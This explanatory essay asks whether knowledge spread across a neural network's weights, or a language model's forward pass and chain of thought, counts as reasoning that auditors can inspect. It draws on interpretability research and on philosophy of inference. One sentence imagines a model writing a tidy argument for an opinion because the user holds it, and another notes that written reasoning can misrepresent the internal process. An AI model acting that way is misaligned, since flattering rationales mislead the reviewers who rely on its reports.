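# Can knowledge spread across a neural network's parameters count as reasoning that reviewers can inspect?

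## Where a neural network keeps its knowledge, and what a reviewer can look at

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and they are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to the right one. After a great many shifts, training stops and the weights stay fixed. Whatever the network has learned about grammar, chemistry or French cities is stored in those weights.

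Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights. People now use the models' answers in work that auditors, courts, journal referees or safety investigators have to check. These reviewers judge a result partly by how someone reached it, so a right answer is not always enough. It therefore matters whether the weights, or the computation that uses them, contain anything that counts as reasoning and that a person could follow step by step.

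A rule-based program, an older kind of AI, stores its knowledge as readable statements of the form "if A and B, conclude C". One that handles loan applications might contain the rule "if monthly debts exceed half of monthly income, refuse". Anyone can print the rules, find that one, object to it and delete it without changing the text of any other rule. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had an explanation system that showed doctors the rules behind its advice. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, the major difference is that a rule-based system can present the rule it executed, while a language model computes in a highly nonlinear way that current tools can only partly reverse-engineer.

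### One run through a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each input token with a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers, and all the others the network computes to produce its output, are its activations. They vary with the input and the program discards them afterwards, whereas the weights are the same for every input.

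The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design, has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the list for "it" can take in something from the list for the noun it refers to. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list *h* by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function σ to every number that results, and multiplies by a second matrix:

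$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The *b* terms are also weights. In the original transformer, σ was the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number σ outputs is the activation of one neuron.

Both parts add their result to the running list instead of replacing it, so after any layer the list equals the starting list plus everything the parts have added so far. Barez and colleagues call this fact central to the study of these networks because it lets a researcher split the total into one contribution per component. The contributions are not independent, however, because each part computes its own from the total so far, so changing an early one also changes the later ones.

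After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks a token. One run through this process is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the program adds each new token to the input and runs another forward pass to get the next one.

### Two facts in four numbers

A network with two inputs, two outputs and four weights is enough to show how weights hold knowledge. Let the pattern (1, 1) stand for Paris and (3, 1) for France; let (1, −1) stand for Rome and (1, 3) for Italy. This matrix holds both facts:

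$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Running it means multiplying each row by the input, entry by entry, and adding the products. Paris gives 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 and 2×1 + (−1)×1 = 1, which are exactly the numbers for France. Rome gives 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1 and 2×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 3, which are exactly the numbers for Italy.

Setting any one of the four weights to zero to delete the fact about Paris also damages the fact about Rome. With the top-left weight at zero, for example, Paris gives (1, 1) instead of (3, 1), and Rome gives (−1, 3) instead of (1, 3). If the network used (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome, the first column of the matrix would be (3, 1) and the second (1, 3), so setting one column to zero would remove one fact and leave the other intact.

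The version with a column for each city uses what Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a local representation, in which each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. They wrote that in such a network "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The network re-creates a pattern when a cue arrives, using connections that each help store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place where one memory is stored.

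Spread out does not mean hopelessly mixed, though. The matrix above is a sum of two others, one per fact:

$$W = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand matrix turns Paris into France and Rome into (0, 0), and the right-hand one turns Rome into Italy and Paris into (0, 0). *Learning in PDP Models*, a teaching text on these early networks, gives the general method. Each fact gets its own matrix, made by multiplying every number in the output pattern by every number in the input pattern and scaling the result (here by one half, because there are two input units). The matrices for all the facts are then added together. The response to a new input is a blend of the stored outputs, each weighted by how similar its stored input is to the new one. Paris and Rome do not interfere with each other because their patterns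 are perpendicular, or orthogonal (1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0).

An input that lies between them, (1, 0), gives (2, 2), half France and half Italy, although nobody stored anything about it. Hinton and colleagues considered this blending one of the scheme's main attractions. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, the same weight changes make it output that gorillas like onions too. They also accepted the drawback that no sharp line separates a genuine memory from a plausible reconstruction.

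Could a reviewer with only the four weights recover the two facts? No. That person could just as well suppose that the cues were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and would then read off two quite different "facts", (1, 0) → (2, 2) and (0, 1) → (1, −1), whose matrices also add up to W:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cues (2, 1) and (1, −2) also work, with outputs (5, 3) and (0, 4). Any perpendicular pair works, and there is one for every angle. The Paris and Rome split is the right one because of the inputs the matrix has been given, which can't be worked out from its four numbers. Researchers who try to split the weights of real language models face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Philosophers also disagree about whether such a component would be a separate belief.

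A distributed network can still follow rules. Touretzky and Hinton (1985), in *Symbols Among the Neurons*, described a network that worked as a production system interpreter, a program that finds a rule whose conditions match the current situation and applies it. Both the symbols and the rules were patterns over many units. But they built the network to do this, and a network trained in the ordinary way isn't guaranteed to follow rules.

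### More features than dimensions

The two-fact matrix had just enough dimensions for its two patterns to be perpendicular. A third pattern in the same plane could not be perpendicular to both. Large networks seem to need far more patterns than they have dimensions, and the leading explanation for how they store them is superposition.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for some property of the input or the task, such as "is written in French". A layer holds features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small trained networks doing this. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example small enough to work out by hand, in which a network stores two features in a single number. Each feature is either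 present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores the first minus the second. A result of 1 means the first feature is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the result is again 0.

How much this matters depends on how often the two features coincide. Suppose each is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the other. They then coincide on one input in ten thousand, and a reader that uses ReLU recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. A reader that can only scale and shift the stored number recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. The same survey describes three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. A ReLU reader recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone. When all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, so no reader can distinguish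 this case from one in which none is active.

Most properties of text are rare in this way, so the trade-off often benefits the network, but it makes the network harder to read neuron by neuron. If directions outnumber neurons, most directions cannot line up with a single neuron, and each neuron responds to several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

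However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the two-fact matrix, both input units are polysemantic because each is active for Paris and for Rome, yet the two cities' patterns are perpendicular and do not overlap. The patterns are at 45 degrees to the units, so a rotation would give each city its own unit. No rotation can do this for features in superposition, because there are more features than units. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers some indirect evidence that real networks resemble the small ones: both have clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each of these two causes, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

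### What there is to examine

A reviewer who wants to know how a language model reached an answer can look at four things. Two of them are the weights, which are the same for every question, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computed for this particular input. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relates these to a distinction from the philosophy of mind between dispositional and occurrent states. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because it is inactive but still available. When the same person actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement is occurrent, because it is happening at that moment. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional states and its activations occurrent ones.

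The match is rough, because a model that reads in its instructions that a meeting is on Tuesday may carry that fact in its activations long before it needs it. But the distinction still settles part of the question, because reasoning happens at a particular time and leads from some considerations to a conclusion. A sleeping person is not reasoning about Paris, however much they know about it, and neither is the matrix W while it has no input.

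One reply draws on Hinton and colleagues, who proposed thinking of the weights as a very large set of plausible inference rules, each a tiny "microinference" from one small feature of an item to another. On that view, the weights store ways of inferring as well as facts, so they hold something closer to a skill than to an encyclopaedia. That may well be right, but a skill is also a disposition. A chess player still has it between games, and someone who wants to know why the player gave up a rook in Tuesday's game has to look at that game. Similarly, a reviewer can learn from the weights what a model is apt to do, but a question about one decision concerns what happened on one input.

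The remaining two objects are easier to access. The first is the chain of thought that many models write before the answer, each token of which is fed back as input for the next forward pass. Chalmers calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it is already in sentences, but warns that it often misrepresents the internal process and probably omits much of it. The second is the finished product, such as a proof, a computer program, a diagnosis or a decision to refuse a loan. A reviewer can sometimes check a product without knowing how it was made. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof line by line regardless of who or what wrote it. To check a loan refusal, a reviewer also needs to know the reason for it, because even the right decision is faulty if it was made for a forbidden reason.

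### Four tests for reasoning that a reviewer can inspect

A clerk checking a supplier's bill might write, "We received twelve chairs. The agreed price is £40 each. Twelve times 40 is 480. The bill says 540, so the supplier has charged £60 too much." A reviewer can inspect this ordinary piece of human reasoning because it passes four tests.

1. There are separate steps between the question and the answer, and they are about the matter in hand: the count, the price, the multiplication, the comparison.
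2. The steps caused the answer. Had the agreed price been £45, the multiplication would have given 540 and the clerk would have paid.
3. A person can read the steps.
4. A person can judge each step right or wrong, by counting the chairs, looking up the contract and redoing the sum.

With small changes, the story can pass some of the tests and fail others. An experienced clerk might glance at the bill and correctly feel that it is too high, without any separate steps. A clerk with a grudge might decide to refuse payment and do the sum afterwards. Every line would then be readable and true, but none would have caused the decision. The paper would look the same as if the sum had come first, so the causal test needs evidence from outside the page even when the reasoner is human. Notes in a private shorthand fail the readability test. A line such as "let me look at this again" may be separate,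 readable and even useful to the clerk, but it makes no claim that could be right or wrong.

The first test requires steps "about the matter in hand", which for a loan decision means steps about income and debt. A forward pass consists of an enormous number of separate multiplications, each of which can be printed out and checked as arithmetic. If those counted as steps, every computer program would pass and the tests would be useless.

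Being able to read information from a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result about suitable untrained networks with random weights. An observer can tell from the activations of such a network whether any given pair of input features is present together, even though no later computation depends on that information. The survey therefore grades claims about features on six levels, with "some decoder can read it" near the bottom. Causal claims rank higher and require changing the feature to see whether the behaviour changes through the expected route.

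Passing the fourth test takes more than a list of active concepts. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even with the complete proposition, a reviewer would still need to know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal or is only supposing it, because they would assess each of those differently. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states that links each state to any earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. A full and accurate log would give a reviewer much the same material as the clerk's note. In 2025 Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable technique for producing one.

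The two-fact matrix fails the first test because it maps Paris to France in a single multiplication, with no intermediate result about either city.

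## Philosophical accounts of reasoning and how neural networks fare under them

Unlike the two-fact matrix, a forward pass through a real language model has many intermediate results. Whether any of them are steps of reasoning depends on what reasoning is. Philosophers have mostly discussed reasoning under the name "inference" and with people in mind.

The standard example of inference comes from Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*. Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. They also know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. They conclude that the streets are wet and choose their shoes accordingly. Philosophers agree that this is an inference but disagree about what makes it more than a sequence of three thoughts.

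### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

One thought can cause another without the thinker inferring the second from the first. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee because he believes he has seen her, and then notices the stain on his shirt. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. Boghossian adds a second case, in which one thought causes another directly but there is still no inference. Whenever a certain depressive thinks about how much fun he is having, the thought makes him think of how much suffering there is in the world.

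Boghossian holds that reasoning must also meet a "taking condition", which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. This would explain why a mathematician minds hearing that an argument is strong but not deductively valid, while a scientist may not, since the two take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. It would also explain why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. Without the proof in between, they can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

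The obvious account of "taking" is that the reasoner also believes that the premises support the conclusion. Boghossian objects that this requires too much of children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks that nobody would hide there and leave a bicycle in view, and concludes that the friend is behind the hedge. He is reasoning, although he may have no concept of a premise. The other objection is that the account leads to a regress that philosophers have known about since the nineteenth century.

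### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a short comic dialogue about three statements from geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, refuses to accept Z, and challenges Achilles to force the conclusion by logic. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write this down as a further premise, C, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles has to add D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he has to add E, and months later he is still adding premises.

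Every premise Achilles adds is true, and the Tortoise accepts them all. But adding premises doesn't help, because the Tortoise would still have to draw a conclusion from them, and it refuses to.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, points out that if Achilles offered a rule instead of a premise, the Tortoise could accept "From A and B infer Z" and still not infer Z. If accepting the rule means only agreeing with it, the rule is as useless as C. If it means being disposed to infer Z from A and B, the Tortoise will do so, but then it is the disposition that produces the inference. So any reasoner, human or otherwise, must sometimes go from premises to a conclusion without first consulting a statement that permits the step.

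The same regress threatens the idea that reasoning is following rules. John Broome, whom Boghossian quotes, defends a version of this idea in which a reasoner constructs a conclusion by applying a rule to the contents of their beliefs, such as the proposition that it rained. Broome contrasts this with mental "jogging", in which someone rehearses the premises and an automatic process supplies the conclusion. Rule-following also seems to include taking, since someone who follows the rule of answering every email on arrival treats an email's arrival as a reason to answer it.

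But applying a rule seems to require an inference, such as "this is an email, the rule covers emails, so I must answer now." Wright (2013) explains the problem in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*. If every inference follows a rule, and following a rule always takes an inference, then each inference requires another, without end, and nobody ever reaches a conclusion. Making the process unconscious doesn't help, because an unconscious mechanism can't complete an infinite series either.

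Boghossian responds by treating rule-following as a basic, unanalysable notion. Wright gives up the taking condition. He argues that even a thinker who registers that the premises support the conclusion must still move from that state to the conclusion without registering anything more. If that move is acceptable, Wright sees no reason to forbid moving directly from the premises to the conclusion in the same way. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the condition, arguing that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

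### Whether weights can be built-in rules

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, stop the regress by treating the rules as built into the reasoner, so nothing in it has to state them. A rule is built into a system if, other things being equal, the system produces a representation that fits the rule's "then" part whenever it has one that fits the "if" part.

Weights can do this job. Let *p* be 1 when a network represents that it rained and 0 when it doesn't, and let *c* be 1 when it represents that rain makes the streets wet. A single neuron can then compute

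$$q = \text{ReLU}(p + c - 1)$$

If both premises are present, *q*, which stands for "the streets are wet", is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is present, *q* is 0. If neither is, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. So *q* is active only when both premises are present. Multiplying and adding with the weights (1, 1 and −1) is itself the step from premises to conclusion, so the weights are not a third premise that some part of the network must first interpret.

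However, this neuron handles only rain and streets, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wouldn't call its rule logical. Modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q", works on every subject. Boghossian illustrates this with the physics premise that if something is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, it has no Cauchy surface. A reader who understands neither term can still infer that *x* has no Cauchy surface if *x* is a Malament-Hogarth space-time.

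To do this, a network would need representations with reusable parts, so that the same weights respond to the pattern "if F then G" whatever F and G are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this constituent structure. A sentence has it because there is a right way to divide it into meaningful parts, whereas a photograph of a banana can be cut anywhere and the pieces will still show parts of the banana. Spreading information over many units doesn't rule out constituent structure, since Touretzky and Hinton built a rule interpreter whose symbols were patterns over many units. Whether ordinary training produces anything similar is an empirical question.

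Mistakes make it harder to tell whether a network has a rule such as modus ponens built in. People don't always follow modus ponens either, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a rule can be built into a mind that often breaks it, provided the lapses come from interference by another system or from a lower-level fault such as brain damage. But a network on working hardware has no lower-level faults, since every multiplication is correct even when the answer is wrong. If a model draws the right conclusion about rain and then fails on a reworded version, either another part of the network interfered or the rule it learned was narrower than modus ponens, and the outputs alone may not show which.

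### A forward pass and a page of written steps

Boghossian's account is the hardest for a forward pass to satisfy. It covers reasoning that a person does, and the person must be aware, or able to become aware, of why they are moving from some beliefs to others. A forward pass doesn't qualify unless the network has that kind of awareness. Fast, automatic processes in the human brain don't qualify either, so the account applies the same standard to humans and machines.

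A written chain of thought has a better chance of counting as reasoning. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit's claim that a simple robot cannot reason because it can't ask itself whether one proposition follows from another and let the answer guide what it believes. A language model can write "does that follow from the second line?", answer no, and try something else. This satisfies something like the taking condition if the sentences express what the model accepts and the answer changes what comes next, but the wording doesn't establish either. Boghossian also denies that premises are someone's reasons simply because the person would cite them if asked. Citing them is good evidence, but a reason must have had an effect on what the person concluded, and people too sometimes cite reasons that had none.

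Carroll's regress shows that human reasoning contains steps that no further reasoning supports, so an automatic step alone can't disqualify a process as reasoning. This answers a possible objection from Broome's account, that a chain of thought is only "jogging" because the model writes some words and an automatic process supplies the next one. Broome (2012) draws the line more usefully. Most people are disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but the disposition works through a calculation, which distinguishes it from mere causation. By that standard, a model that writes 8 + 7 = 15, carries the 1 and gets 125 has calculated, as long as the later lines depend on the earlier ones. A model that gives 125 immediately may have calculated inside the forward pass or may have stored the answer. Broome's full definition also requires conscious attitudes, so on a strict reading neither model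 reasons unless it is conscious.

Functional accounts require much less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote a definition by Hilary Kornblith on which inference is any interaction among representational states "on the basis of their content". A forward pass meets this definition if its activations represent things and affect one another because of what they represent, and even the rain neuron would qualify. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider the definition too broad because it also counts early visual processing as inference. They require constituent structure and a logical rule, but not awareness.

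They support this with an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. People read a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p appeared for 50 milliseconds, between masks that kept them from noticing it. This made q easier for them to process. Flashing q did not do the same for p, although the statement had brought both to mind. We would expect a plain association between the two to work in both directions. If people can apply modus ponens without awareness, the speed and automatic character of a forward pass don't count against calling it reasoning. The sentences in a chain of thought have constituent structure, but producing them counts as reasoning only if the process that does so is sensitive to that structure.

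Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish inference from association by what can change each. Someone who learns that bananas are red, and that their earlier experience with bananas was a prank, stops inferring that a banana is yellow. An association doesn't respond to evidence in this way, and weakens only when one of the two things repeatedly appears without the other. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) apply this test to language models in *How LLMs Might Think*. They conclude that if the models think at all, they think only by association, because their transitions can be changed only in the ways associations can.

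That is plausible for training, which shifts the weights a little at a time over many examples, but less plausible for a trained model responding to a prompt. If the prompt states that all bananas in a story are red, a good model will answer that a banana in the story is red, without any retraining. The statement may only be a new cue that triggers a different association, but a critic could say the same about the person who learns about the prank. The verdict therefore depends partly on whether the test is of the weights alone or of the weights together with the prompt.

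Some philosophers also deny that association and inference are separate. Gottlieb and colleagues describe Cameron Buckner's example of lions that normally avoid giraffes, which can kick them, but have learned to attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lion judges a new scene by its similarity to old ones. Buckner counts this as inference. On that view, a forward pass that classifies a new case by its similarity to earlier ones could also count as inference.

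Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* keeps the distinction but doesn't require self-awareness. In Siegel's example, a customer in a post office queue suddenly thinks that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone, face and way of handling parcels, but couldn't name any of them. Siegel counts this as inference because the customer is responding to information, and the conclusion is only as well founded as that information. A forward pass can meet this standard if the answer is a response to what the network represents and if it makes sense to call the answer well or badly founded.

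Having information isn't enough for reasoning, as Siegel illustrates with a virtual reality experiment. Participants had to pick tall yellow blocks off a moving belt and set them aside. Sometimes a block shrank after they had picked it up, while they were looking at it, and many participants still put it with the tall ones. Siegel supposes, for the sake of the example, that they saw the change but didn't respond to it. Similarly, a network may not use a fact that a researcher can decode from its activations.

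Wright proposes that someone infers a conclusion when they accept the premises and accept the conclusion for that reason alone. Pascal's Wager, the argument for believing in God because of what a believer stands to gain, doesn't qualify because a desire is among the reasons. The clerk with a grudge doesn't qualify either, and a model wouldn't if it wrote a tidy argument for an opinion because the user holds it. Wright admits to having no further analysis of what makes something a thinker's actual reason.

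Harman's account differs in separating reasoning from logic. Logic concerns which propositions follow from which, while reasoning is a way of changing one's beliefs, so modus ponens is not a rule about what to believe. A person who believes p and "if p then q" may notice that q is absurd and give up p instead of accepting q. Or q may be true but too trivial to be worth remembering. Harman also thinks it is sometimes reasonable to keep beliefs one knows to be inconsistent, if there is no easy way to repair them.

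A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so any change of view has to happen in the activations or the text. A chain of thought that tries an answer, finds that it leads to an impossible result and drops it looks more like reasoning in Harman's sense than a neat derivation does. Harman's distinction between reasoning and implication also limits what a reviewer can learn from a neat derivation. If the derivation is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the model may have reached that conclusion in some other way.

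### The dispute over language models

*Language and Thought (2025)* holds that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many subjects. Its standard for success is relaxed, requiring only that the models regularly make reasonably good inferences about causes, logic, mathematics and the like, and do more than recall memorised text.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that language models perform only statistical inference. A language model with a limited context window is a Markov process, meaning that its next-token probabilities depend only on the text currently in the window. The function from each text to those probabilities is called a Markov kernel. Training fits the kernel to patterns in a body of text but doesn't force it to follow logical rules. Højer concludes that what looks like reasoning is a set of regularities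 the kernel has learned from the data.

A language model can correctly be described as a Markov process, but that doesn't settle whether it reasons if reasoning depends on how a system gets its answers. A program that applies modus ponens and one that looks up every answer in a huge table have the same Markov kernel if they always give the same outputs, although only the first applies a rule. A real model can't be a complete table, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has 4,699 digits. The model has to compute its answers somehow, and the Markov description doesn't specify how.

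Højer considers whether a transformer's complexity makes a difference, and replies that it is still a model trained to give the most likely next token. But how a model's states arose in training doesn't settle what role they play now. A clerk may have learned multiplication by copying a teacher's examples until the answers matched, but when the clerk multiplies twelve chairs by £40, the result still serves as a step in checking the bill. This example doesn't show that a model's states play such a role, which would take evidence from inside the model.

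Højer also proposes two ways to measure how closely a model respects logic. The first compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after a rewording that makes no logical difference. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 before the rewording, and 0.7 and 0.3 after it, the distance between the two distributions is 0.2. A perfectly logical model would score 0. The second tests whether the model gives a probability close to 1 to conclusions that follow by a rule such as modus ponens.

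Checking that a model's answers stay the same under rewording is useful to a reviewer, who has good reason to worry if rewording a loan application changes the decision. Harman's work suggests an objection to the second test, which checks whether a model accepts everything that follows from its beliefs, because sensible reasoners don't draw every such conclusion. An imperfect score on either test doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues note that a mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

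Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, focus on abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to a likely explanation. When someone asks a model why a car won't start on a cold morning, it might suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, then pick the battery as more likely. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model is producing the kind of sentences that usually follow such questions, even though its answer reads like a mechanic's reasoning. They say it has no grounding in the physical world and no way to check whether its explanation is true.

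Floridi and colleagues are right that the wording is weak evidence. The training text is full of explanations, so a model could learn their form without learning to weigh one against another. But this is again an argument from origin. Floridi and colleagues accept that models can recombine what they have learned in new ways and answer many questions about causes, so a model may still compare the battery with the oil before it chooses. The lack of physical experience may limit what its states can mean, but this objection is weaker in mathematics, because mathematicians can't physically experience prime numbers either. Floridi and colleagues also say that a model's need for outside tools to verify its answers confirms their view, but that standard would imply that a clerk who uses a calculator isn't reasoning about the bill.

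Floridi and colleagues base part of their case on evidence of poor performance, which goes out of date quickly. They wrote in December 2025 that the appearance of reasoning can break down on truly novel problems, and that language models are not reliably accurate at complex mathematics. They also cite a 2024 test in which Payandeh and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt asked for a critique. That result is about two particular models, and Floridi and colleagues accept that better models give more coherent explanations. They also attribute failures to a lack of understanding and successes to patterns learned from many examples, so neither outcome is much of a test of their claim.

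Højer's evidence of inconsistency comes from papers from 2024 and 2025, so it can't establish how models from late 2026 behave. Anyone could apply the two measures to a newer model, but according to Højer, the result would only illustrate how stable the kernel is.

### Reasoning and inspectability

MYCIN, the rule-based medical program, passes the four tests quite well. Its steps were separate, they produced the advice, and a doctor could read them and object to them. This may have been reasoning on Kornblith's account, but it wasn't on Boghossian's, because the program didn't take its premises to support its conclusions. A doctor could check the advice without knowing which account is right.

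The customer in the post office is the opposite case. If Siegel is right, the customer reaches the thought that the clerk is kind by reasoning, but has no steps to show anyone. A forward pass could likewise meet a reasonable definition of inference and still give a reviewer nothing to read.

The awareness that Boghossian requires is also the reasoner's own, and a reviewer may not share it. A person who does a sum silently knows how they reached the answer, but nobody watching can check the steps. Conversely, a psychologist could vary the clerk's tone, expression and way of handling parcels, see which changes altered the customer's opinion, and so learn more about the basis of that opinion than the customer knows. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a network by changing its activations, whether or not the network can output any description of them.

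## Philosophical arguments over whether distributed weights hold separate beliefs

A researcher can change a network's activations to learn what an answer depended on, but only if the network has parts the researcher can change separately. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some networks have no separate parts for individual beliefs. They were asking whether people have beliefs at all, but their argument depends on whether one stored item can affect an answer while another has no effect, which a reviewer of a network's decision also needs to know.

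### Propositional modularity

People explain what others do by citing beliefs and desires. Philosophers call the theory behind these explanations folk psychology, or commonsense psychology. Ramsey and colleagues hold that it assumes "propositional modularity", which consists of three claims about beliefs. First, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is about something and has its effects because of what it is about. Third, beliefs help to cause other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

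In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough to reach that conclusion. In folk psychology, he could have relied only on his belief about the train, although he has known about the hotel for years. A reviewer would want to know which belief he used, because if the train did run that morning, an inference based only on the train fails.

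Older models of memory store beliefs separately. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts. A search through the network may finish without activating the node for "cats have paws", and a programmer can delete that node and leave the rest alone.

### Sixteen statements in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge whether 16 statements about dogs, cats and fish were true. It had 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. Its 73 adjustable numbers were 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights out of them, and five biases, which are constants added to the totals of the hidden and output units. Eight input units encoded the animal and eight the property, so "Dogs have fur" was entered as 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every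 true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

When the input is "Dogs have fur", the hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and the output unit combines these into "true". Eight input units are on, so the calculation uses 32 of the 64 weights between the input and hidden units, along with the four weights leading to the output unit and all five biases. The network uses many of the same weights and biases for the other fifteen statements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a causal role in a particular answer.

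Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new belief would be an identifiable added node. Networks A and B differ in many places, but according to Ramsey and colleagues, none of these differences is the new belief. A third network, trained on a few more statements, would differ from both. All three would represent that dogs have fur, yet they would share nothing that a theory of weights and units could describe. Folk psychology, by contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions.

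Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks like these turn out to be the best psychological account of human memory, and not just a description of the hardware that runs it, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things released) doesn't exist. Philosophers call the view that beliefs don't exist eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether the condition was true.

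### A rule hidden in the input codes

In the codes for the sixteen statements, six of the property units always switch on in pairs, which complicates the argument. Scales, fins and gills each use one pair, and the other properties combine these pairs. Fur, for instance, uses the fins pair and the gills pair. A dash in the table marks a statement that was not in the training list.

| Property | Code | Pairs on | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
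|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scales | 00110000 | 1 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | 1 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | 1 | – | false | true |
| fur | 00001111 | 2 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | 2 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | 2 | true | – | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | 3 | true | true | false |

A network could therefore get all sixteen right without storing sixteen facts. A statement about dogs or cats is true if at least two pairs are on, and a statement about fish is true if exactly one is. Two hidden units are enough to apply this rule. Let *s* be the number of pairs that are on, and let *f* be 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. Each unit switches on when its total is above zero:

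$$h_1:\; s - 3f - 1.5 > 0 \qquad\qquad h_2:\; 3f - s - 1.5 > 0$$

The first unit is on for the seven true statements about dogs and cats, and the second is on for the three true statements about fish. The output is "true" if either unit is on. Removing the first unit changes those seven answers from true to false and leaves the other nine unchanged.

No part of this hand-built network is the belief that dogs have fur, so Ramsey and colleagues would be right about it. But we can still identify which of its separate parts produced any given answer. So a network may compute in separate steps even if it has no separate part for each proposition. These steps wouldn't satisfy a reviewer, though, because they count pairs of input units and have nothing to do with animals.

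It is unclear whether Network A learned the rule. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training list. Learning the rule would explain both answers, but so would the simpler possibility that the network treated cats like dogs.

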